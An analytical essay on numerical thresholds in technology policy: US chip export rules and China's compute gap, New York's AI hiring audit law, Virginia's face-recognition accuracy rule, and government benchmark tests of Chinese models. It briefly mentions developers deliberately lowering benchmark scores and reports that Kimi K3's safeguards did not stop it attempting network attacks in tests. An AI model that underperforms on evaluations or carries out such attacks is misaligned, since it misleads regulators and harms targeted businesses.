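In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. So officials had by then recognized what TPP left out, but they corrected for it in a letter to Nvidia instead of in the published formula. In July officials said they would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, in return for 25%.

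The H20's score stayed at 2,368 while officials treated the chip first as harmless, then as dangerous, and then as something to bargain over. The formula therefore can't have determined how they treated it in 2025.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a rule in January. A chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still needs a licence for export to China, but officials now review each application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials set these limits just above two chips they wanted to allow, whereas in 2022 they had set the limit just below a chip they wanted to stop.

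The rule fixed some older weaknesses. It was the first of these general rules to include a processor's memory bandwidth (BIS had begun to control memory chips separately in December 2024). An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment to confirm the specifications. The buyer must screen its own customers, and sales to military users remain forbidden.

The total TPP of a product sent to China is also capped at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. To send that many, Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s within the US. The cap therefore offers some protection against that scenario, but it depends on American demand for the chip, not on how much computing power in China would be dangerous.

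### Renting instead of buying

None of these versions stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were forbidden to buy. Chinese-owned firms needed a licence to buy these chips for their own data centres abroad, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026. But a foreign cloud company could buy the same chips and rent them out.

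BIS acted on this in November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

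The new line equals about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

TPP is a speed, so this limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. At the chip speed Clark assumed for estimating training costs, 758 H100s would take a little over six months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for models, and more than five years to reach 10^26. That is a real obstacle to training a very large model, but a weaker one if good models can be trained with much less compute, as Anthropic's disclosure about Claude suggests. A company could also rent chips below the limit at several unconnected sites, which wouldn't help much with one big training run but would work for experiments or for serving customers.

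### DeepSeek's chips and the $5.6 million

The best-known evidence about the first rule came from DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 threshold. The H800's slower links seem to have made training harder without preventing it. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication.

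The report also contained one of the most widely quoted figures in AI policy, $5.576 million to train V3, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the main training run, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and a small amount of later training. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, and the cost of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would have cost more than $60 million.

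In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of building a leading AI model, or even a leading AI company. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Some commentators concluded that export controls were pointless because a Chinese company could match American ones with a few million dollars and inferior chips.

The calculation was fine, and for the amount of computing involved the sum wasn't even especially low. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

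6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Under Clark's method, that would have cost about $2.3 million in chip time, less than half of what DeepSeek reported. The impressive part was that such a good model needed only 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that the episode supported export controls. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and thought it had probably obtained them through both legal purchases and smuggling. Amodei runs a competitor and wanted stricter controls, and the number of chips was never confirmed. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because having more chips is still an advantage when better methods let a company do more with each one.

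V3 is a fair measure of how much the A800 and H800 mattered. It also gives a sense of what the newest threshold, on remote access, allows. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s and repeat the whole V3 run in about five months without anyone needing a licence.

### How large China's shortage is

China has far less AI computing power than the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range is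 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

A comparison of two sites doesn't give a national total, but production figures point the same way. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint for now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. So the limited supply of memory, a component that doesn't affect TPP, may be holding China back more than any TPP threshold.

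Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All the 910C chips (Huawei's main AI processor) sold by March 2026 come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents by Cottier and Bye's figures. If both estimates are about right, China was renting more computing power than those chips could supply. The forecast for 2027 predates the new rule and is now probably too high.

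Supply was already tightening before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market after a surge in prices. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get the same computing legally. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary, lists smuggled and rented chips among the reasons Chinese developers had been able to stay close to the American frontier.

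### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

The controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars. After the April 2025 decision on the H20, it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it couldn't sell. It said it had also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia could have spent money from those sales on research.

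But these are losses only if Nvidia would otherwise have had spare chips to sell. When customers elsewhere are waiting, a factory can make chips for them instead of for China. BIS recognized this in the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. The H20 charge was different because Nvidia had already made those chips for China when the policy abruptly changed. That loss came more from the sudden change than from having a performance threshold.

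The worry about substitution is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead, funding its research and writing their software for its chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them. It suggests this could eventually put China at the centre of AI development. Once developers have adapted their software to Huawei's chips, lifting the controls might not bring them back to Nvidia.

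This is the stronger of the two objections, but it concerns the long run. In the short run, Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make rather than by demand, so sending it more customers doesn't immediately produce more computing power. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output from Western hardware. They also thought that Beijing would want its own supply of chips in any case. If so, American sales would slow China's switch to domestic chips without preventing it, while adding to China's computing power. CFR reaches much the same conclusion and would keep the controls.

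This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the TPP formula, because the US also restricts the machines that make chips. Without those restrictions, Huawei would find it easier to replace the chips Nvidia can't sell. A shortage of computing also doesn't prove that the controls have slowed China's military modernization, which is their official purpose. CSET called that an open question in 2023.

### Whether frequent revision is a failure

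According to CSET, the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year, so the number of revisions is weak evidence against them. How long each gap stayed open and how much was exported through it are more useful measures.

| Gap | Open from | First closed | Time open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full arithmetic with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
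| Fast memory with weak arithmetic (H20) | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened that summer | 17 months |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years |

The first gap was an understandable mistake for a regulator to make with a new formula. BIS fixed it within about a year, leaving Nvidia with a much worse chip to sell. But during that year, Chinese companies bought chips that they would keep using to train models long afterwards. BIS can't take back chips that companies already own, so a year's delay in export controls does more lasting damage than a year's delay in a reporting law.

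This also explains why BIS seldom gives much warning. Companies asked for longer notice to prepare, but BIS replied in 2023 that delaying the first rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

The gap for rented chips is harder to excuse. Officials asked for comments on it in 2023, and outside experts described it clearly. TPP worked well enough once the government had decided to act, so closing the gap didn't require a better formula. The reversals over the H20 and H200 also came from officials changing their minds about how much to let companies sell, not from repairs to the formula.

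So revising the formula has been workable, at least when officials did it to correct its flaws. Judging every chip individually would give exporters less certainty and officials more room to bargain, as the H20 shows. A score that a company can calculate in one line and a laboratory can test is worth keeping, even if the threshold has to change. BIS could shorten the gaps by checking, before it publishes a rule, what the best chip just under the threshold could do in both training and everyday use. That check would have exposed the H800 in advance, and probably the H20.

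The 12 million TPP line will need the same treatment. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 2027. Better algorithms will undermine the line, though faster chips won't, because it measures total computing power rather than the number of chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as estimated in the arguments over training thresholds, then by August 2027 a company could do with 12 million TPP what takes 24 million today.

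## Hiring ratios as a test of bias

New York City's hiring law requires employers who screen applicants with software to publish an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Unlike the chip export rules, the law sets no threshold for passing or failing. Few employers have published a ratio.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is:

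42% / 60% = 0.70

US agencies adopted guidelines in 1978 that include the *four-fifths rule*. Under the 2024 edition from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. The employer then has to justify its selection method, for example with data showing that it predicts how well people do the job. If two methods work about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. So a low ratio starts an inquiry, much as crossing a compute threshold would under Heim and Koessler's proposal. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the law on adverse impact applies to AI tools.

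The ratio is unstable when few people apply. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply and the employer selects 6 of the men. Selecting 4 women gives a ratio of 0.67, which is below the line, and selecting a fifth raises it to 0.83, which is above the line. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and 600 men selected, one extra woman would raise the ratio by less than 0.002.

The guidelines allow for this. A low ratio may not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

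z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A result of 1.96 or more is conventionally considered statistically significant. Rates of 60% and 42% give 2.55 with 100 applicants in each group but only 1.80 with 50, although the impact ratio is 0.70 in both cases.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If a tool passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, even though the tool rejects women ten times as often as men. If it passes 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75.

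### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that gives job candidates, or employees up for promotion, a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
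- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including those of people

An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, and an interview and references 30% each, is therefore covered, but one that weighs all three equally is not, unless it can use the score to overrule the other two.

A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must post the ratios on its website, along with the selection rates, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

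Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The small-numbers problem also appears in another of the city's examples, where the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors are allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but the groups left out are mostly the smallest minorities.

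### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers, so it differs from the accuracy scores used for face recognition. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough pool. The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play online games, then used a model to compare their play with that of at least 50 of the employer's current staff. Playing like the current staff may or may not predict good work, and the ratio would be the same either way. The federal guidelines require separate evidence about job performance once a method shows adverse impact, but New York's audit has no such requirement.

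The calculation also leaves out people who never applied. If an advertisement discourages women from applying, so that 1,000 men and 20 women apply, and the tool selects 100 men and 2 women, both groups have a selection rate of 10% and the ratio is 1.00. The federal guidelines make an exception where an employer has discouraged some groups from applying, but an auditor can't detect that discouragement from selection rates.

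Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants don't give their sex. The published ratio is 1.00. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 50/140, or 36%, and their ratio 0.71. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) did this calculation for New York's published audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex for some applicants. It found that the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants reduced the share to 28%.

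For tools that give scores, the city's formula compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, but the top 20 might be 16 men and 4 women. An employer that interviewed only those 20 would have a ratio of 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither this formula nor the city's earlier one, which compared average scores, can reliably detect bias. They work at Holistic AI, one of the firms that carry out the audits.

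An auditor can pool results from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another does the reverse. Each has a ratio of 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 1.00. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much adverse impact a pooled ratio can miss. It examines about 4 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Although pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, about 11% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants when examined separately, after a statistical correction for the false alarms that so many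 comparisons would produce. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so these figures are uncertain too. But the federal guidelines judge each job separately, so by that standard the reassuring overall ratio was the wrong one to look at. The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would predict and would not show up in a comparison of groups.

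### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

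The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have emailed their notices to applicants. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software, or may have received a bad audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using the tools for New York jobs.

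Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had ratios below 0.8, but the reason is not public.

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, counting each tool and position separately, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is much higher than the first study's 2.3% mostly because it counts audits instead of individual ratios, and each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

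The audits weren't very reliable either. Under the city's definition, the denominator is always the rate for the most-selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. A few audits used invented applicants. At least one of these generated the scores with a random-number function, so its ratios couldn't show how the tool treated real people.

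### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

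*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so this review couldn't have caught an employer that had wrongly published nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but they also report the city's response. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

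That refusal leaves the biggest gap, because a rejected applicant seldom knows what software an employer used or how much weight it had. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. It could use some of that money and staff to look for employers that should have published an audit but did not.

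### A poor metric or a loose scope

Critics of the law object that the impact ratio is a poor measure of bias, and that employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion". A poor metric alone would leave the city with many audits that revealed little, whereas employer discretion alone would leave it with only a few audits, but informative ones.

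Both complaints are right, since New York has few audits and many are uninformative. But the loose scope did more damage, because a better formula wouldn't have helped with an employer that never published anything. A wider scope would have produced many more ratios, even if crude. Weak enforcement made this worse, since an employer that stretched the definition ran little risk of a challenge.

The federal four-fifths rule also gave employers a reason not to publish their ratios. Wright and colleagues estimate that fines for ignoring the New York law would come to at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on adverse impact a low priority, but applicants can still sue. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper not to publish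 it.

Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives that score or ranking. This would be much easier to check, because an inspector could examine the software's output without reconstructing how managers made each decision. In New York, employers only had to publish the number, and whether the law applied to them depended on a vague description of how they made decisions. The case is therefore better evidence against vague legal triggers than against numerical ones.

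They also suggest that a future law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. That would make the number matter more, but it would also give employers more reason to game it, which they could do by pooling their data with others' or choosing a favourable period. A minimum would work better as a reason to examine the tool, which is how the federal guidelines use 0.80, than as an automatic ban.

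### The case for publishing a crude ratio

Before the law took effect, the public could see almost nothing about how these tools treated different groups. The 116 audits are a poor sample, but outsiders could see from them that about half contained at least one ratio low enough to justify a closer look. The law also requires employers to report how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. Without that count, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have calculated how far the missing data might change the ratios. Publishing the ratios gave critics specific figures to dispute, as it did with the Army engineers' cost-benefit ratios.

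Calculating the number may also change what employers do. Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law's design, but think its most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The employer that stopped using the tools in New York is slight evidence for this, though nobody knows whether its applicants were better off afterwards.

The defence is weaker for job seekers. Even trained students often failed to find an audit, and none of the published audits explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Some companies also claimed far more than a ratio can support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit seems to have left out how many people were in each group.

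The city could fix much of this without a better formula. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all the audits on one public page. Reporting results separately for each job would remove most of the distortion from pooling, although the ratios would be noisier because each would cover fewer applicants. Employers could also publish the same ratios for applicants whom people screen without software. At present, readers can't tell whether a tool with a ratio of 0.75 does better or worse than the company's human recruiters would.

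## Benchmark scores in laws and official reports

New York makes employers publish a hiring ratio but sets no pass mark. Until July 2026, Virginia did set one for face recognition, which police could use only if the algorithm had found the right person at least 98% of the time in a federal test. Hardly any other AI law seems to depend so directly on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks for scoring AI systems. Officials more often cite benchmark scores to support a claim, for example that a Chinese model is eight months behind American ones.

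### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The legislature passed such a statute a year later. Six lobbyists for Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, helped bring about the change, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, which cited the Virginia Mercury.

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required an algorithm to have shown "at least 98 percent true positives within one or more datasets" in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The algorithm also had to perform about equally well across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but the law gave no number for that. Reaching the required score brought permission rather than the extra duties that a compute threshold brings a developer,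 so the dangerous mistake was to approve a bad algorithm.

Even specialists misread the rule. Biometric Update described it as a maximum error rate of 2% regardless of demographic group. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for police and prosecutors from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, also describes 98% "across all demographic groups". The law required 98% on only one dataset, as the legal critique *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* pointed out. The state's purchasing office was stricter in practice. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least three datasets in NIST's search tests, or on five in its tests of whether two photographs show the same person.

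### What a true-positive rate leaves out

A true-positive rate describes only searches for people who are in the database. It doesn't count false matches, so software that returned every photograph in the database would score 100%.

Virginia's list of approved algorithms relied partly on search results labelled "R=1, T=0". In NIST (2019), R is the number of candidates the tester examines and T is the similarity score a photograph must reach to count as a match. With R at 1 and T at 0, the software always returns its best candidate, however poor the resemblance. If the suspect isn't in the database, that candidate is always the wrong person. A slide presentation by NIST's Patrick Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in such cases as 100% (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*).

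Suppose police run 1,000 searches of a database of one million photographs, using an algorithm with a true-positive rate of 98%. The number of wrong candidates depends mostly on how often the suspect is in the database.

| Searches where the suspect is in the database | Top candidate is right | Top candidate is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 784 | 216 |
| 500 | 490 | 510 |
| 200 | 196 | 804 |

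The algorithm would have met Virginia's standard in every row.

Police can reduce false matches by setting a threshold, so that the software returns only photographs above a certain similarity score. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares algorithms at a threshold where 0.00003 of comparisons between different people produce a match. That is a low rate for checking one traveller against one passport, but not for searching a million photographs of other people:

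1,000,000 × 0.00003 = 30 false matches

If each search is treated as a million separate comparisons, the false match rate would have to be one in 100 million to get only one false match in every hundred searches. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently. With a threshold that strict, police would also miss more of the people they were looking for. A useful rule would therefore have set a maximum false match rate and required 98% true positives at that setting.

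Virginia had other protections. Police couldn't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and the state's model policy had to include a check by another examiner. But people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers. Grother's slides include the cases of two men whom police arrested after incorrect matches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

Grother's slides also list what the tests provide, such as absolute and relative performance. "Certification" and "Procurement" each have an exclamation mark in front, which programmers use to mean "not". If that is the intended meaning, Virginia used the tests for certification and procurement even though they weren't designed for either.

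### Error rates across groups

NIST published its main study of demographic differences in December 2019. It reported that false positives varied much more between groups than false negatives did, and that the differences appeared in many algorithms but not all. Virginia's number therefore covered false negatives, the kind of error that varied less. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that searches of 1.6 million mugshots produced more false positives for African American women. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a careful buyer didn't have to choose between fairness and accuracy.

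Better photographs won't remove these differences. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera can make software miss a true match, but NIST finds that false positives occur even with pristine images, mainly because some faces resemble each other. An algorithm can also mistake members of a group for one another if its developer trained it on too few of their faces.

The gaps remain. In one example that Grother presented in June 2026, an algorithm gave a false positive in one in 16 searches for East Asian women, roughly 80 times the rate for Eastern European men (about one in 1,300).

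British police have had a similar problem with the tool they use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the government. Eastern Eye reports that at one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In 10,000 searches per group for people who weren't in the database, about 4 searches would return false matches for white subjects, 400 for Asian subjects and 550 for Black subjects.

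Police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but they reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's article of the same title. Some of the lost leads were probably correct, so the complaint had some basis. But the episode shows that approving an algorithm guarantees little if police can choose the threshold afterwards.

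The government has since chosen a replacement made by Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. This finding is more useful than a single accuracy score because it applies to particular settings, but police have to use those settings for it to apply.

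Virginia never learned how well its own rule worked. The legislature had asked for an analysis of accuracy across demographic groups, but no police department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). But in a survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it. Two had withheld this to protect investigations, and the third hadn't known it had to report. Departments that had never considered the technology mostly cited a lack of money or staff, or gave no particular reason.

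The rule expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now contains no score for campus police and again forbids them to use face recognition unless a statute expressly authorizes it.

### Why the EU fixed no benchmark score

The EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks without setting a pass mark. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk:

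- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The drafters therefore set numerical thresholds for business reach and compute, but not for benchmarks.

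The Act doesn't explain this choice, but there are good reasons for it. No benchmark score tracks systemic risk closely enough for everyone to accept it. Like other ability tests, benchmarks also require a finished model, and a developer could lower the scores on purpose.

Thresholds based on benchmark scores can go out of date even faster than compute thresholds. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The Act lets the Commission update the benchmarks through delegated acts, which is sensible, but it leaves developers less certain about when a model below the compute threshold might be designated.

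### US government tests of Chinese models

The US government publishes scores for Chinese AI models, based on tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Officials use the scores to argue for policy, but no legal duty depends on them.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek covered three models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI found that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The performance scores support the first claim but not the second, because a weaker model isn't necessarily dangerous to use. The security results are more relevant to whether it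 is dangerous.

In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The next spring CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, as summarized in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

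In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, concentrating on hacking. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. By that measure, Kimi K3 was a little under half as good. But it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. The gap therefore looks much larger if only the most serious kind of success counts.

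The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 (from another Chinese company, Z.ai) reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so completing 60% as many steps does not mean Kimi K3 did 60% as much as the American models.

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network. CAISI also reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. Small businesses have reason to worry about these findings even if American models are much better hackers, because the danger depends on what Kimi K3 can do and whether anything stops it. The comparison with American models is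 relevant to which country is ahead in AI.

### How many months behind

Analysts usually convert a score into a delay by finding the date when the best closed model first reached the score that an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, has now. If the best closed model first reached 70 in September and an open model scores 70 in December, the open model is three months behind.

The same gap in points can equal different numbers of months. Closed models in this example gained five points a month, so a 15-point gap equals three months. If they had gained 2.5 points a month, it would equal six months. Faster progress at the frontier can therefore make open models seem closer in months even if the gap in points stays the same.

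Two estimates from late 2026 of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by a factor of about two. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka, using scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

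They don't contradict each other, because Raschka's covers general ability and Epoch AI's covers one field. The Kimi K3 results also suggest that Chinese open models are particularly weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* names distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible explanation. Distillation could explain the weakness if the American models refused most requests for help with hacking, since a developer would then have few such answers to copy.

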